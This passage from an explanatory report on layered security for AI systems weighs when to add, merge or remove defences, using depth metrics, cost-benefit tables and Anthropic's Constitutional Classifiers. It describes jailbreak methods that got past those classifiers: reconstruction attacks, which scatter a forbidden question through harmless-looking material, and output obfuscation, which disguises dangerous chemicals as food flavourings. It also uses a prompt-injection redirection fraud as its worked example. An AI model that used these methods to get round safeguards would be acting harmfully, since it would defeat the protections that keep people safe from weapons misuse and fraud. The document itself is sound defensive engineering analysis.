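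Many routers also allowed unlimited attempts. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told the CERT Coordination Center that its routers locked for five minutes after five attempts, and that trying every PIN would therefore take almost eight days. It planned to lock the feature after ten wrong PINs until the owner reset it, which would make this kind of guessing impractical.

*STACK* (2026), by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, reports that staged attacks have also defeated pipelines of AI safeguards. The researchers' own summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), advises developers not to reveal which component blocked a request. Every refusal should have the same format and take the same time, because a quick refusal could identify an early filter. The summary also recommends keeping filter models separate from publicly available ones. The researchers still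 regard defence in depth as a sound principle. Their test pipelines used smaller models than commercial systems probably do, but the filters were allowed to block far more harmless requests than a real service could tolerate.

Limits on the number of attempts work well with uniform refusals. If a service suspends an account after 50 blocked requests, an attacker who needs 200 attempts can succeed with about four accounts, while one who needs 10,000 must create about 200, which the service is much more likely to notice. However, uniform refusals give a customer whose harmless question is blocked no hint about how to rephrase it, and repeated false alarms may cause the customer to lose the account. The company can reduce this problem by recording the real reason for each refusal for its support staff.

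### Deep, narrow and strong

A security budget buys more protection when there are fewer routes to defend. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who divides a fixed budget among the connections in a system. The attacker pays to cross each connection, and the costs along a route add up. The same spending raises the attacker's cost less when the attack surface is larger. Barth and colleagues compare this to building a wall across a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks to reach the same height.

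If only one part of the system is worth attacking, the defender should spend the entire budget on the narrowest set of connections that separates it from the attacker. The best plan changes if something valuable lies along the way. In one example, attackers gain something by taking over a web server and more by reaching the database behind it, and the defender should spend half the budget on each. Defending only the database lets attackers take over the web server at no cost, and defending only the web server gives them five times the return of the even split.

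The second barrier is worthwhile in this example because the first target has value of its own. The model assumes that neither barrier has a hidden flaw and that an attacker who spends the required resources always gets through. It therefore leaves out the most persuasive reason for a backup, which is that the first barrier may have a flaw nobody has noticed.

Barth and colleagues also considered defenders who do not know all the routes in advance. A defender who gradually moves money towards the connections that attackers use can eventually do almost as well as the best fixed plan, but only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move money freely. This approach might suit a company that loses small sums to refund fraud, but not one that could lose its whole customer database in a single attack.

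Mell, Shook and Harang (2016), in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, proposed measures for both the number of barriers and the number of routes. Mell and Shook worked at NIST and Harang at the US Army Research Laboratory. They argue that a good arrangement is deep, narrow and strong, and they define the first two as follows:

- *Depth* is the smallest number of different vulnerabilities that an attacker must exploit on any route to the target.
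- *Width* is the smallest number of different vulnerabilities that the defender must repair to cut every route.

Both measures count a repeated vulnerability only once, because an attacker who can exploit it on one machine can probably exploit it on the next. The invented example below applies both measures to three routes to the support company's customer records.

| Route | What the attacker must exploit | Different vulnerabilities |
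|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Prompt injection; a missing check on which record the assistant may open | 2 |
| Help page | Open editing rights; prompt injection; the same missing check | 3 |
| Staff account | A reused password at the office log-in; the same password at the database | 1 |

The depth is 1 because a single stolen password opens both doors on the staff route. The width is 2 because the company could cut all three routes by fixing the passwords and adding the missing check. Another filter on incoming email would make the first route harder but leave the depth at 1. Fixing the passwords would cut the staff route, raise the depth to 2 and reduce the width to 1.

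Calculating the exact values is very slow for large networks, so Mell and colleagues developed faster approximations. In a simulated network with ten layers of 100 points each and 300 different vulnerabilities, one of their methods estimated the depth in 0.3 seconds on an ordinary laptop. They tested the methods on randomly generated networks, including some based on a published account of how the Stuxnet worm could spread through industrial control systems. The tests show that engineers can calculate the measures quickly, but they don't show whether networks with better scores suffer fewer break-ins.

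The measures also simplify correlation by treating two vulnerabilities as either the same, so that exploiting the second takes no extra effort, or different, so that each counts as a full barrier. Two LLM judges whose misses have a correlation of 0.43 fall between these cases. Mell and colleagues left out the strength of each layer because they found it too difficult to assign reliable values. A route with three trivial obstacles therefore scores better than a route with two formidable ones. Because the method works from known vulnerabilities, it also cannot reveal an undiscovered flaw in the one barrier that protects everything in a company.

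## Deciding whether to add, merge or remove a layer

Companies usually choose defences one at a time, for example when somebody proposes another filter after an incident. Whether the filter is worth adding depends on what the existing defences stop, what the filter would cost and what an attacker who took it over could do.

### An order for the decision

Engineers can work through the decision in this order:

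1. Name the attack and the harm it would cause.
2. Remove whatever the task does not need.
3. Limit the remaining harm with fixed rules.
4. Consider a detector only for the harm that is left, and choose one that misses different attacks from the existing layers.
5. Test the assembled stack on attacks and on ordinary traffic.
6. Make one person responsible for the new layer.
7. Write down the result that would lead the company to remove it.

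The first half of this list resembles the *security design order of precedence*, which Ross and colleagues adapted from safety engineering. This order ranks designers' options from most to least effective. Designers first try to eliminate the danger through design, then to reduce it through design changes. If neither is enough, they add protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training, which they should avoid relying on alone. Ross and colleagues also quote a warning that added controls rarely make up for poor engineering, although "security controls overlaid on a sound, secure design can be quite effective".

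Suppose the support assistant serves business customers, who often ask it to redirect a delivery. The company worries that a thief will forge a customer's email address and persuade the assistant to send goods to a rented warehouse. This description covers both the attack and the harm. "Prompt injection" would be too vague, because it identifies a technique but not what the company could lose, so nobody could work out which tool to remove or how much a defence was worth.

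Customers need to redirect deliveries, so the company keeps that tool. It removes the refund tool and card numbers, which aren't needed to redirect a delivery. It then adds a fixed rule that the assistant may redirect one delivery per email, worth no more than £20,000, and must pass larger requests to an employee. The thief cannot get the assistant to redirect more than £20,000 of goods with one email, however persuasive it is. CaMeL's policies and Meta's Rule of Two also belong at this stage.

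The company depends heavily on this rule, so it has to be reliable. Ross and colleagues give four criteria for a protective mechanism: nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small and simple enough for people to assess. A spending limit can meet all four. A guard model cannot be small and simple enough to assess, which is a good reason to consider one only after the rules are in place.

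### Comparing the benefit with the cost

On average, a new layer is worth having if the yearly harm it prevents exceeds its yearly cost:

N × m × s × h > F + R + C

The left side is the harm prevented. N is the number of serious attempts a year, m is the share of them that all the existing layers miss, s is the share of those missed attacks that the new layer would stop, and h is the average harm from a successful attack. N × m × s is the number of additional attacks the new layer would stop each year. On the right side, F is the cost of false alarms, R is the running cost, and C is the expected loss from an attacker compromising the layer itself.

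The figures in this example are invented. The support company faces 200 serious attempts a year, and 5% get past its existing stack. These ten cost £20,000 each, or £200,000 in total.

The company is considering two detectors. One is an extra LLM judge that reads the email, as the existing judges do. The other is an order-history check, which ignores the wording and compares the new address and the sending mail server with the customer's past orders. Tested alone, each might stop 180 of the 200 attempts. But the extra judge stops only two of the ten attacks that currently succeed, while the order-history check stops eight.

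| Per year | Extra judge | Order-history check |
|---|---|---|
| Additional attacks stopped | 2 | 8 |
| Harm prevented | £40,000 | £160,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Running cost | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Expected loss from compromise | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Total cost | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Net result | £20,000 loss | £100,000 gain |

The false-alarm cost could represent 2,000 legitimate requests that each take £5 of an employee's time to sort out. The running cost includes computing, and Ross and colleagues also count integration, documentation, training, slower performance and the work of maintaining evidence that a control is effective. The expected loss from compromise assumes a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over the detector and causes £2 million of damage. The attack on the Trivy scanner shows why the calculation should include this loss, which a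 company could easily forget.

### Inputs that would reverse the answer

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the answer for each detector.

| Input | Value in the example | Extra judge becomes worthwhile | Order-history check stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 200 | Above 300 | Below 75 |
| Share getting past the existing stack | 5% | Above 7.5% | Below about 1.9% |
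| Harm per success | £20,000 | Above £30,000 | Below £7,500 |
| Share of those attacks that the detector stops | 20% or 80% | Above 30% | Below 30% |
| Total yearly cost | £60,000 | Below £40,000 | Above £160,000 |

The decision about the order-history check is fairly safe, because it would stay the same even if the number of attempts or the harm per success fell by more than half. The decision about the extra judge is closer, and a company that expected attempts to rise by more than half might reasonably buy it.

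The share of missed attacks that a detector stops is the easiest of these inputs to measure before buying. The company can run the new detector on attacks that got past its existing stack in tests. If the order-history check stopped 40 of 50 such attacks, the true share would probably be between 67% and 89%, well above the 30% it needs. If the extra judge stopped 10 of 50, the range would be about 11% to 33%, so it would probably not pay for itself. These ranges assume that the test attacks resemble the ones the company will face.

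That assumption may not hold for long, because attackers adapt. For example, thieves might learn to choose addresses near a customer's usual warehouse, until the order-history check stopped only a fifth of the attacks that get past the other layers. The check saves about £13,300 a month if it stops four fifths of those attacks, but only about £3,300 if it stops a fifth. It would still cover its costs in the first year if thieves took at least two months to adapt, but it would lose £20,000 in each later year.

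How the company installs a detector can also affect whether it is worth having. If the company isolated the extra judge completely, the expected loss from compromise might fall almost to zero. The judge's total cost would then be about £40,000, the same as the harm it prevents. The order-history check is harder to isolate because it needs access to customers' orders. If its yearly chance of compromise were 6% instead of 1%, its total cost would rise to £160,000 and cancel out its benefit.

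The company should also set its fixed rules before it works out whether any detector is worth its cost. If it lowered the redirection limit from £20,000 to £5,000, the ten successful attacks would cost at most £50,000 a year. The order-history check would then prevent no more than £40,000 of harm and would not be worth its £60,000 cost. But the lower limit would send more requests to employees, so the company would have to include their time in the comparison.

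Buying both detectors makes little sense with these figures. Once the order-history check is running, the remaining attacks cost £40,000 a year, so even a perfect second detector could not prevent £60,000 of harm.

### Rare but catastrophic harm

An average can be a poor guide when the worst outcome would destroy the company. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody steals the whole customer database, at a cost of £20 million. A layer that would always prevent the theft saves £20,000 a year on average, so at £60,000 a year it costs more than it saves.

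The company might still be right to buy the layer. If the company has £5 million in reserve, the theft would put it out of business, and £60,000 a year may be a reasonable price for avoiding that. People buy insurance for similar reasons, although they expect to pay more in premiums than they receive. Much of the harm would also fall on customers, whose losses the company may have left out of its estimate.

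The probability of theft is also uncertain. The layer would pay for itself on average if that probability were above 0.3% instead of 0.1%, and few engineers could confidently tell the two apart. Ross and colleagues avoid relying on an average through their principle of *commensurate protection*, under which the strength of each part's protection should match the worst harm its failure could cause.

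A hidden flaw in the existing stack can have a similar effect on the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the support company's stack has a flaw that lets all 200 attempts through. If the order-history check does not share the flaw and still stops four fifths of them, its expected saving rises from £160,000 to £312,000. An extra judge with the same flaw would not stop any of the attempts that the flaw let through.

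This reasoning can justify too many layers, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any layer to prevent. The company should therefore ask whether the layer would stop the specific catastrophe it fears, and whether the layer could cause one. Suppose the chance of a database theft is 1 in 1,000. A scanner would prevent four fifths of these thefts, but it needs full access to the database, which creates a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of the same theft. Adding the scanner would raise the total chance to about 1.2 in 1,000. Deleting old records would reduce the loss from a theft without creating a new way into the database.

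### Merging two layers

A company with a weak layer can sometimes gain more by merging it with another layer than by adding a third. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with dangerous weapons, are a well-documented example.

Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. A language model generated the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, with the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

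Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that exploited the division between the classifiers. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking material, such as a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings.

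Another classifier that read only the answers could have missed the same disguises, so Anthropic merged the two classifiers into one that read both the prompt and the answer. The existing type of prompt classifier also worked well when it could read the answer, so the merger needed no new training method.

The combined classifier made attacks harder but needed 50% more computing, because a larger model now checked the answers. Anthropic reduced this by having a small classifier check every exchange first and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier. The probe reuses calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

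| Arrangement | Computing cost (two separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the lightweight first check, because each one leads only to a closer look. The probe passes about 110 exchanges to the larger classifier for every one that the system finally refuses. However, the larger classifier never examines an attack that the first check misses. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier tests, even though this meant flagging many harmless exchanges too.

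The new arrangement accounts for only part of the improvement. When Anthropic introduced the two-stage system, the computation needed fell by a factor of 5.4, but the updated large classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but their own version of the two-classifier system already refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall therefore came before Anthropic merged the two classifiers. The final system also refuses slightly more real traffic than the single combined classifier did. Anthropic published all these figures itself in January 2026.

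Merging works best when two layers do the same kind of work on different parts of the same evidence. If the support company had one judge reading incoming emails and another reading outgoing replies, it could replace them with a single judge that reads the email, the proposed redirection and the reply. If the single judge cost another £15,000 a year and stopped the same two additional attacks as the extra judge, it would be worthwhile, even though the extra judge was not.

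The company should not merge a judge with the redirection limit, because the limit holds even if a thief fools the judge. If the judge decided when to apply the limit, a thief who fooled the judge could avoid the limit too. Even a sensible merger of two classifiers removes a possible backup, because an attacker then has only one to fool. Cunningham and colleagues note that their combined classifier could have worked alongside a separate classifier for answers, but they chose the simpler design.

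### Testing, ownership and removal

A detector can work correctly while the software around it fails. During the 2025 tests, one person appeared to have found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had recognised the harmful answers, but the surrounding software had sent up to 128 more *tokens* (words or parts of words) after each alarm. Tests of the classifier alone would not have revealed this. Ross and colleagues state the general principle that a combination of trustworthy parts is not necessarily trustworthy, so engineers have to assess it as a single unit.

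Tests on ordinary traffic are just as necessary, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined stack refused harmless prompts that none of its layers had refused alone. Anthropic tried its final system for a month in a *shadow deployment*, in which a system classifies real requests but doesn't act on the results. The support company could do the same with the order-history check and have employees review the redirections it would have blocked. At 2,000 false alarms a year, one month would produce about 170, enough to show whether the £10,000 estimate was realistic.

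Once installed, a layer needs a named owner to review its alarms, control its credentials and repeat the tests whenever the company or a supplier changes the model. Such an owner might have noticed that nobody had cancelled LiteLLM's exposed key.

The owner also needs a condition for removing the layer, preferably set before people become attached to it. Counting successful attacks is a poor test because the numbers are small. With an average of 10 a year, the company could easily see anywhere from 4 to 16. The extra judge would reduce the average to 8, with a likely range of 3 to 14, so the company could not tell from one year's count whether the judge was helping.

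Repeated tests make the decision clearer. The company might remove the order-history check if, in two successive tests, it stops less than 30% of the attacks that get past the other layers. The company could first have the check record its verdicts for a month without blocking anything, to see which attacks only that check would have stopped.

This condition suits a resource-intensive detector but not a backup that needs few resources. If the email judges stop every test attack, the redirection limit will appear to do nothing, even though it is the layer that limits the loss when the judges fail. Ross and colleagues warn that poorly designed lines of defence can hide a developing danger. Here, the judges could hide that a software update had disabled the limit. Engineers should therefore test the limit with the judges turned off.

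Removing a layer also means removing its access. If the company turns off the order-history check but leaves the check's database password valid, it loses the protection and keeps part of the risk.

### A score for useful complexity

The comparison leaves out a cost that is difficult to express in pounds, which is how much harder each new layer makes the whole stack to understand. Alevizos (2025), in *A Complexity-Informed Approach to Optimise Cyber Defences*, proposes a score that separates harmful complexity from *beneficial complexity*, the kind that useful layers bring:

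effective complexity = d* − β × d_b

Here d* measures how closely the controls are connected to one another and to the attacks they address. The beneficial part, d_b, is an average of three scores between 0 and 1: *diversity* (how much the controls differ), *independence* (how far they fail separately) and *coverage* (how many kinds of attack they address). The weight β, also between 0 and 1, determines how much these benefits count.

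Alevizos applied the formula to eight controls against attacks that misuse command-line and scripting tools. In the case study, d* was 16 because the software that monitors individual computers interacts with every other item on the chart. Members of the security team scored the controls, which gave a d_b of 0.70, and Alevizos set β at 0.5. Effective complexity was therefore 16 minus 0.35, or 15.65.

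The formula is not much use for deciding whether to add a layer. Neither β nor d_b can exceed 1, so even a perfect set of controls would reduce the score by only one point. By the method in the case study, a ninth control that interacted with the monitoring software would raise d* by a full point. The beneficial part could not increase by as much, so adding the control would always make the score worse, however many attacks it stopped.

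The calculation has other problems. Alevizos's stated rule for d* gives 7, not 16, when applied to the published chart. Alevizos also chose the value of one term to make the equation fit, so the case study could not test the wider theory that links complexity to how quickly defences improve.

The three scores are more useful for deciding what to ask about a proposed layer. In the case study, dividing the network into separate sections scored 0.9 for independence but only 0.1 for coverage, meaning that it fails separately from the other controls but addresses few of the attacks. The monitoring software scored 0.2 and 1.0, as it depends heavily on other controls but addresses all of the attacks. A company could use such scores to choose which layers to test, and then measure how much coverage each one adds. It could account for complexity by estimating how many extra hours engineers will need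 to review the stack after each change.

### What official guidance recommends

Ross and colleagues, writing for NIST, say that their design principles can conflict and that designers must understand the conflict. But they tell designers not to rank the principles or apply them in a fixed order. (The order of precedence ranks types of protective measure, not the principles.) Under their principle of reduced complexity, a design should be "as simple as practicable", though they accept that some complexity is unavoidable. They do not explain how to tell when another layer adds unnecessary complexity.

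Ross and colleagues come closest to a rule in their discussion of costs. If two designs are equally effective, the better one may be the one whose trustworthiness costs less to demonstrate. This will usually be the simpler design. The choice is harder when an extra layer stops more attacks but also makes the design more difficult to check. They list the costs and benefits to consider in that case but give no formula for weighing them.

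Newer guidance deals specifically with AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint work of six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has since published the guidance as a web page, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which it last changed in September.

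The agencies' advice supports both adding layers and keeping systems simple. They warn that every component of an agent widens the attack surface and that a failure in one component can spread through the others. They also recommend defence in depth, and Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes their advice to "implement a layered defence and strict access controls". When discussing complexity, they recommend continuous monitoring and stronger security controls, both ordinary and AI-specific, but they do not explain there how to judge whether another control would add more risk than it removes.

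The agencies give clearer advice about what to do before adding controls. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. They also suggest considering simpler alternatives, such as eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it. Until security methods mature, they advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. A layer that is easy to remove fits this advice better than one that other systems depend on.

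Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that NIST and two other US agencies listed ten voluntary practices in October for dealing with agents that get out of control. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance closely resembles the support assistant. An organisation uses an agent to sort customers' requests and look up their accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its permissions, and gives it broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation could have prevented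 or limited this attack by reducing the component's access, checking permissions for every request and separating the agents. All three measures come before a detector in the order of decisions.
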